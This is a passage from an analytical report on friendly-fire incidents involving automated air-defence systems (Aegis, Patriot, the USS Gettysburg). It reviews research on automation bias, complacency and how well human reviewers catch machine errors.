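Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, were already reviewing the Navy's tests of Aegis before the shootdown and reported three weeks after it. In the sea trials, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was coming when other aircraft left the test range. Such trials tested whether a crew could hit an attacker it expected, but gave little evidence of whether it would spare an airliner. The official report on the shootdown hardly examined such questions. By Ding's count, its 153 pages mention Rogers more than 70 times and never mention RCA. The Navy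 did later fund a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only with an operator's approval, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes an operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot system from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken identity is much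 more likely.

Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the engagement logic while it was running. An operator who doubted the software could stop an engagement but could do little to steer later ones.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army left the war very confident in the mode.

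In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He had read research showing that people who monitor automated systems lose vigilance over long quiet periods and are slow to take back control. He warned the people who developed the system and its training, without effect, and wrote a paper that he did not publish at the time. The Army later reduced both its crews' experience and their training.

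On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed their own position was under attack, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, and they fired a missile that killed both airmen.

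Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is meant to prevent this by sending a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in the war and that the same weakness had appeared in training exercises. The panel wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it. Paul Scharre, whose history of autonomous weapons Ding quotes, writes that testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

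Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar and disabled the battery, causing no casualties.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. Under this arrangement, a missile would leave once three conditions held together:

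launch = automatic mode on + track classed as a ballistic missile + launcher ready

About a week later, radar interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the units should prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two of the three conditions for firing were already met. His order met the third, and the first available launcher fired.

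There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor activated its seeker, detected a nearby US Navy F-18 and steered into it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

An Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer's reprimand for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, responded by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot units could then engage only with specific permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. The change effectively removed Patriot from the war, which did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

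The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Air and missile defence systems had to remain under "positive human control". Hawley says nobody had clearly defined that phrase, and he thinks that in practice it often meant having somebody at the console.

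### The Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. These shots followed a captain's decision, unlike the launch that hit the F-18 in Iraq. The Navy published its investigation a year later, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length.

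The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier's strike group, but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with it. The cruiser rejoined on 18 December and took no part in planning the group's 21 December attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. Its IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions and tracks.

On the evening of the attack, the strike aircraft took off at about 5 p.m., and Link 16 was down from about 6 until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans had expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to say he was concerned.

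As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before it fired. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. When the two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens, the crew tagged them "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

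Most of these failures removed evidence that the jets were friendly. A crew that knows its IFF is broken will give little weight to a missing reply, but the watchstanders on the *Gettysburg* did not know theirs was broken, so they could take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

The first crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. About a minute later the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

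The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice that something was wrong, when friendly symbols appeared at 11:25 p.m. on what the staff had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a cease-fire but did not for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. An order in the first minute might have prevented the second shot.

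The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was "unable to help him regain it". But they also wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the group's total risk.

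The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means subordinates keep speaking up until the senior officer responds. The summary doesn't mention the faulty equipment. But at a press briefing the same day, a Navy officer told The War Zone and others that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies.

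Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, made more specific allegations months before the report came out, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. By his account, the ships were under orders to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly. One operator on the *Gettysburg* got a valid IFF reply from the jet, but the ship lost sight of it during the helicopter landing and mislabelled it when it reappeared. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer also alleges that the ship's software arrived with known faults that nobody had told the crew about.

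Eyer's informants are anonymous, so these details remain allegations, though the Navy's later admission about IFF software makes the last one more plausible. If the order was as he describes, it made the missing data much more dangerous, because a friendly aircraft that could not prove its identity would become a target by default.

### Bad luck, bad organisation or bad software?

Among these cases, the F-18 is the best example of what Perrow called a normal accident, in which small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Interference created a track, standby status gave an ordinary order a new effect, automatic mode turned the order into a launch, and the interceptor's seeker found the wrong object. If any of these had been absent, the pilot would probably have lived. Commanders had improvised the standby rule as a safety measure after the Tornado because the automatic mode offered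 no better way to get a second look, so a design decision contributed to this accident too.

The Tornado shootdown fits Perrow's theory badly. Testers had seen the system confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, and exercises had exposed the IFF weakness, so neither fault was a surprise. The theory is also hard to test. Every accident seems to support it, but a decade without accidents doesn't count against it because the theory doesn't predict how often they will happen.

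Research on high-reliability organisations starts from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as examples. Their staff stay wary even when things go well, and they learn from small errors. In an emergency they defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. These organisations can centralise authority in some situations and delegate it in others, which would resolve Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge.

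The *Gettysburg* fits this explanation best. Its crew did not properly report the equipment failures up the chain of command, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and a staff that had heard the jets' call for help gave no order. Hawley says that Patriot units also fell short of this standard in 2003 and still did in 2017.

But good organisation may not last. On 6 May 2025, four months after the *Gettysburg* incident, the *Truman* lost another jet when a wire that stops landing aircraft failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes this to a faulty damper, and says poor maintenance, low manning and insufficient training contributed. Carrier flight decks are a classic example of high reliability, but this one was evidently not reliable enough after months of combat. Ding points out that much of the original research on high reliability looked at operations outside combat, where safety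 did not have to compete with other goals.

Ding's own explanation begins years before the accident. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only at the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change much. The result can be a confusing display, a hazard that nobody found because no users were there to point it out, or a known fault left unfixed.

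Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a requirements document for Aegis, and the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours. Hawley told Ding in an interview that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

This explanation fits the Tornado case, where the faults were known and uncorrected. Ding goes further and doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, given how little time and information they had. That is harder to accept, because telling crews that the system sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles would have taken little effort. A crew that knew this might at least have used its minute to check, though it is unclear whether a minute would have been enough.

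For the *Vincennes*, the answer depends on why the crew reported a descent. If they misread the range, that was a display problem that earlier contact with users might have solved. If the track number was the cause, the answer is less clear. The track number problem looks like one of Perrow's unforeseen interactions, and one later author called it a "freak occurrence", but a researcher whom Ding interviewed said the risk was already well established.

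Ding published before the Navy released its findings on the *Gettysburg*, so that case is a fair test of his argument, and it partly supports him. The IFF software fault affected the whole fleet, so it did not come from one badly run ship. But the Navy found money and began repairs once it had lost a jet, which suggests that priorities mattered as much as the development process. The repairs may also have been easier than they would have been in 1988, because Aegis is moving towards continuous software updates.

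The waterfall process also produced many systems that worked, so showing that it causes accidents would require comparing it with another process. Ding offers one comparison, a planning tool that the Air Force's Kessel Run software unit had built with constant feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the tool began to fail under the load, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. The example is encouraging, but it covers a single 17-day operation, and the tool scheduled flights rather than identifying targets.

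Hawley, who knew Patriot better than most, uses all three explanations. He calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents, recommends the habits of high-reliability organisations and blames the way the Pentagon buys its systems. Using all three seems right for Patriot. The explanations differ mainly in where they suggest spending money first. The Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases are more useful than the F-18 case for deciding that, because people already knew about several of the faults and could have acted on them.

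### Hindsight and the missing count

Investigators already know which track was the friendly aircraft, so every clue that pointed the right way stands out, and the many that pointed the other way seem less important than they did at the time. Hawley calls the Army board's case against the tactical director an obvious example of this hindsight bias. The *Gettysburg* investigators may have had the same bias. They compared the captain's decision with the "totality of information available" to him, a standard that is easier to apply in a later investigation than during a missile attack.

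Evidence from before an accident is less vulnerable to this. The auditors who criticised the Aegis trials did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before flight 655 was shot down. Hawley gave his 1992 paper to the officer who led the Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns, and a technical specialist on the team said it had predicted everything that happened.

Still, people remember the warnings that came true and forget any about systems that then ran for decades without trouble. Hawley himself says that specialists in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many. An army choosing between the two modes needs a rough estimate of how many errors to expect from each.

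The published counts cover too few cases to give a precise error rate. Hawley writes that 2 of 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003 were friendly fire, although the software had classed the Tornado as a different kind of missile. Ding counts 3 of 12, but in one of the 3, an F-16 fired at a Patriot. If 2 of 11 engagements were wrong, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying error rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

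Both counts also omit the friendly aircraft that Patriot correctly left alone. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If 2,000 friendly aircraft and 9 missiles pass through its coverage, it will flag an average of 11 objects as missiles, 2 of them friendly. If only 200 friendly aircraft pass and it still mislabels 2, the share of wrong shots is the same, but the software is mislabelling one friendly aircraft in 100, which is ten times worse.

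According to Air Force Times, a chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation shows that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. More than 30 American warships took part in the Red Sea fighting. These figures give a rough sense of scale for the loss of one jet, but they do not show how often a crew came close to firing on a friendly aircraft and stopped.

Failures to fire should be counted too. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for human permission, as is normal in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship before its defences can stop them. Montgomery argues that policymakers have overestimated both the time available and the superiority of human judgement.

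Automated systems can also fail to intercept a real threat. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown during long continuous operation until the system could no longer track the missile accurately. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction. Ding writes that they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

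## Why do people accept wrong machine recommendations?

Telling crews to trust their machines less might have helped the Patriot crew that accepted a wrong classification in Iraq in 2003, but not the crew of the *Vincennes*, which acted against correct data in the Strait of Hormuz in 1988. A reviewer needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Experiments suggest that people often lack it. They miss a machine's errors in at least four ways, and being rested and sceptical protects against only some of them.

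### Four mechanisms that look alike afterwards

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An officer on a cruiser makes an error of commission if, for example, the software labels an airliner hostile and the officer follows the label, even though the same screen shows the aircraft climbing along a civilian route. The officer makes an error of omission if the software gives no warning of a real missile and the officer does nothing, even though the raw radar picture shows it. An alert officer can make either error in the first minute of a watch.

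Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that has worked well so far. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system checked the engine gauges for faults. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. When watching the gauges was their only job, they missed very few. Complacency therefore seems to be more a way of dividing attention than a form of laziness, with people checking a machine less when they trust it more.

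Vigilance declines even without automation. During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols missed echoes they should have seen, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Within about half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps. An officer who distrusts every label on the screen will still get worse at spotting rare events over a quiet night.

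The out-of-the-loop problem starts once the person notices that something is wrong. Someone who has only been monitoring has to work out what the system has been doing and what state it has left things in, then do a job they may not have done by hand for months. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. When it failed, those who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had been deciding for themselves all along.

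Researchers draw the line between automation bias and complacency in different places. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compare two ways an aid that has always worked can fail for the first time, by giving wrong advice or by giving none. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Others would count a response to missing advice as an omission error, and so as automation bias too. Anyone comparing error rates across studies has to check which of the two failures the researchers counted.

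People sometimes accept wrong recommendations without being biased. If every display is consistent with a wrong label and nobody has told the crew about the fault that caused it, even a careful person will accept the label. Experiments on automation bias therefore have to give people a way to find the right answer themselves.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these problems tend to come together in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which mostly concerned chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to watch the machine, although vigilance research shows that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when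 very little happens.

Manual skill fades without use, and operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than before. They also need time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the missile examples earlier in this report, the crew had either 56 seconds or 6 seconds.

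Bainbridge's argument about checking is the most relevant to decision support. Designers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The person supervising it therefore cannot repeat its reasoning in the time available and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable, so a plausible wrong answer will pass. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

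Hawley's account of Patriot closely fits Bainbridge's argument about skill loss, since the Army shortened its crews' training while relying more on the automatic mode. The comparison is limited because plant operators once had the skills they lost, while most air defence crews have never engaged a real missile by hand. Bainbridge also gave no error rates, which had to come from experiments.

### Choosing a missile or a target

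The US Navy can fire the Tomahawk cruise missile from about 1,000 miles away. Around 2000, the Navy was designing a version that a controller could redirect in flight, and it expected strikes of up to 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, the controller would have to choose which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend one. Cummings, who later ran the four-drone experiment described above, also discussed the result in a 2004 paper on automation bias.

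The participants were 64 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. They had about an hour and a half of training, six practice sessions and a quiz, which six other students failed. Each made two decisions using a printed table of the missiles that could reach the new target and the time left to redirect each one. For one decision, circles next to the missiles showed how they ranked, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. Half of the students using the ranking also had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong. Fellow students timed each decision with a stopwatch.

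The ranking made the students significantly faster, whether or not it was right, but not significantly more accurate overall. Students generally chose the right missile when the ranking was correct, but wrong answers became more common when it was wrong (p = 0.024, so a difference this large would turn up by chance about once in 40 tries).

Cummings and Guerlain's study is weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. The statistical test is meant for pairs of related answers, but each student used the ranking only once. Cummings and Guerlain write that the result does not establish cause and effect, but they took it seriously enough to leave the ranking out of their next prototype.

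Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published a more controlled test in 2007, though with only 18 people. In a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy target and the friendly unit to attack it, under time pressure. The software was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. When it was right, people decided faster than without it.

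People made worse decisions when the software was wrong. With the 80 per cent reliable software, accuracy fell more when the software recommended what to do than when it only organised the information. With the 60 per cent reliable software, both kinds of help made decisions worse when they were wrong. People seem to have relied more on the better software's recommendations, and so lost more accuracy when one was wrong.

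### Nine thousand people and an aeroplane

Showing who is most likely to follow a machine requires experiments with more than a few dozen people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the same test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at drawings of aircraft and used the wing shape and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

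After each answer, an adviser usually made a recommendation, and the person could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described it as extensively tested and trained, or as still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was correct, so it was wrong about half the time whichever description people had read.

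Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

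The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't directly measure automation bias. Someone who changes their answer 16 per cent of the time may be better at spotting bad advice, or may just be more stubborn. The closest measure is a chart of people who did poorly in the practice rounds. The more they knew about AI, the more accurately they used the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

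The respondents also did little better than chance at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. A person who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. In line with this, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

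### A robot that disagrees at random

The task in Horowitz and Kahn's study involved no real or imagined threat to life. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make participants take the decision seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph was shown again without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

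A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. There were 12 rounds, with no time limit on the decision and no feedback on whether earlier answers were right. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the images at all. It disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
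|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, people in the online group were right less often than if they had tossed a coin. Students gave in equally often whether or not the robot was physically in the room, and making it look or speak more like a human had only a small effect. Doubt mattered more, as students who changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 beforehand, against 66 for those who didn't. People in both groups were also less willing to change their answer when they had first identified civilians, so they were harder to persuade to kill than to persuade not to.

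These participants may have reasoned well from a false belief. With two possible answers, and if person and machine make their mistakes independently, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

P(machine right) = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

where h is how often the person is right and m how often the machine is. Take a student who is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 90 per cent of the time. That student should expect the robot to be right in about 78 per cent of their disagreements, and should give in. But the robot was right only half the time overall, so it was right in only 28 per cent of the disagreements.

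The online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85. Because nobody told them the correct answers, they had little chance to find out if they were wrong. Crews can be in the same position, since a wrong classification that leads to no shot may never be noticed.

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The task shows how far people will follow an adviser they know almost nothing about, whereas a crew should know much more about its own system.

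### Cadets do better than the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. It compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country sample who had been to university and were no older than 25.

The measure of automation bias covers only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it in an estimated 18.2 per cent of rounds and the cadets in 8.3 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores.

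In the nine-country paper, Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the public by saying that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. The cadets' results, from Horowitz and Kahn's later study with Samotin, suggest that there is. Background in AI produced the curve in the large sample but did not predict who followed wrong advice in the later study, so the survey's measure of AI background does not seem to capture what protected the cadets.

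Kahn and colleagues think that military education may be the reason. That is plausible but far from established, because people did not enter West Point at random. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and adjusting for a score on five rounds removes only part of this difference in skill. Widespread use of chatbots began in the three years between the two surveys. The design could not detect omission errors, because people could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

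The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of calibrated trust, and the cadets' response would be sensible with a real system. But in this experiment the description gave no information about the adviser's accuracy, so cadets who gave it weight were trusting a label. A supplier's assurance could mislead a crew in the same way.

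Neither group distinguished much between advice from the AI and advice from a human analyst. In the full nine-country sample, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human, but preferred the AI when both advisers were still being tested. These experiments may therefore partly measure a general willingness to take advice rather than a particular tendency to trust machines. Designers can't assume that replacing the software with a junior analyst would solve the problem.

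### Distrust of good advice

People also reject good advice from machines, preferring their own judgement even when there is evidence that the algorithm is better. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In a set of experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human, and they forgave the human's mistakes more easily.

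In air defence, distrusting the machine can be as deadly as automation bias. If flocks of birds have set off three false missile warnings in one night, a crew may hesitate over the fourth warning. Institutions can react in the same way, as the Air Force did when it withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire.

Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis had identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification. The case fits only loosely, because the crew may never have taken that identification in.

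The rejection of good advice is hard to measure. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and that the cadets' training did not help. But their denominator is about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures may include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, true aversion was much lower. They also acknowledge that a person who keeps an answer may be confident in it and have nothing against the algorithm.

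The type of question matters as well. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, participants faced military moral dilemmas with advice from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that it had any standing to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some accepted it as a source of facts but not of advice, and none described following it blindly. These are written comments, and people are not always good at reporting what influenced them, but the contrast with Holbrook's participants is large. People seem more willing to defer to a machine on what an image contains than on whether an attack is right. But when a targeting system labels people "enemy", it can also settle the moral question in practice, because a strike that would be wrong against civilians then looks acceptable.

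### Can students stand in for trained crews?

Pilots and air traffic controllers are the best check on the student results, because researchers have tested both in realistic simulators, and both groups make the same kinds of mistake as the students. In the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down, although in interviews they had said that such a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

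In another study, by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to deal with ice forming on the aircraft. According to Cummings and Guerlain, pilots who got correct advice from a computer did better than pilots with no aid, and those who got wrong advice did worse. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a similar pattern among air traffic controllers. A reliable aid helped them detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than they could by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. It tended to fall further when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though that difference was marginal.

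Experience helps somewhat. In one comparison, pilots with an average of about 440 flying hours noticed more automation failures than people who had never flown, but both groups were complacent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly describes how the interfaces in Airbus and Boeing cockpits contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

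So the student experiments are probably right about the kinds of error that crews make, but their percentages could be too high or too low. Trained crews know the task far better than most survey respondents, which should make them harder to mislead. But the advice in the two largest experiments was wrong about half the time, while a fielded system might be wrong once in a hundred cases or less. A crew would therefore have far more reason to trust the system, and would get much less practice at catching its errors. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera report that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

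Real crews also work in a hierarchy, get tired, and may die if they hesitate, and a twelve-minute survey reproduces none of these conditions. Experiments with serving personnel would be more useful, but they need to measure whether people notice a machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military that used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge descriptions of hypothetical systems. It shows what service members say they would trust, but not whether they would notice a wrong label on a track if they had 7 seconds to look at it. The West Point test comes closer to measuring that, although its participants were still cadets.

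### A thousand recommendations

The number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on how often the machine is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations to attack, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the errors lets 15 through, while one who catches 20 per cent lets 40 through.

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If the better reviewer rejects 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones, that makes 95 mistaken rejections alongside the 35 justified ones. Nearly three out of four of this reviewer's 130 rejections are then mistakes, although the reviewer is doing the job fairly well. A commander who sees only that record may conclude that the reviewer is obstructive, and over time the reviewer may come to agree and stop objecting.

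A second reviewer who also catches 70 per cent of errors, independently of the first, would reduce the 15 remaining errors to 4.5. But that reviewer would also reject 10 per cent of the correct recommendations that the first one passed, losing another 85 or so.

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks approved | Correct attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 |
| One reviewer who catches 20% | 40 | 95 |
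| One reviewer who catches 70% | 15 | 95 |
| Two independent reviewers, 70% each | 4.5 | about 181 |
| Two reviewers misled by the same display | up to 15 | 95 to 181 |

The last row is the most worrying, because a second reviewer who looks at the same mislabelled track as the first may catch nothing that the first missed. In an intermediate case, 10 of the 15 errors might come from a misleading display and 5 from slips by the first reviewer. The second reviewer would then catch 70 per cent of the slips but none of the display errors, leaving 11.5 errors. Evidence from cockpits supports the pessimistic view. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with single pilots, the second pilot did not reduce automation bias.

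Whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The 70 per cent reviewer prevents 35 wrong attacks and loses 95 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong attack is at least 2.7 times as bad as a lost correct one. For the 20 per cent reviewer the figure is 9.5, and for adding the second independent reviewer it is about 8. When the target is a building that may be full of families, and the attack can wait for another look, almost anyone would accept losing that many correct attacks to prevent a wrong one. This is much harder to accept when a lost recommendation was to intercept a missile heading for a ship with 300 people aboard.

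No single experiment shows how often a real crew would catch a machine's errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that this depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the person can detect it, and whether the means of intervening work. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. With the shared display in the table, for example, the record would show two signatures, and both reviewers could be blamed for an error that neither had a fair chance of seeing.

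Making the machine more accurate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong attacks, for the reason Bainbridge gave. Suppose an update cuts wrong recommendations from 50 to 20 in every 1,000. Because the reviewer now sees fewer errors, they grow used to approving and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, down from 70 per cent. The number of wrong attacks that get through then rises from 15 to 16. The size of the drop in the catch rate is assumed, and a smaller drop could leave the new version safer than the old one. A military that measures only the software's accuracy would record the update as a success in either case.

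## Which decisions should be automated, and when should people make theirs?

Designers can also try to reduce wrong attacks by changing which decisions people make and when they make them. Engineers call this task allocation. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up an early guide for air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. By that list, machines should react quickly and repeat routine work, and people should improvise and judge. The list is little help with a decision that needs both speed and judgement, such as whether to fire at a track. A person can make that decision at the moment of firing, hours earlier by setting a rule, or after launch by calling the missile off.

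### What more automation gains and costs

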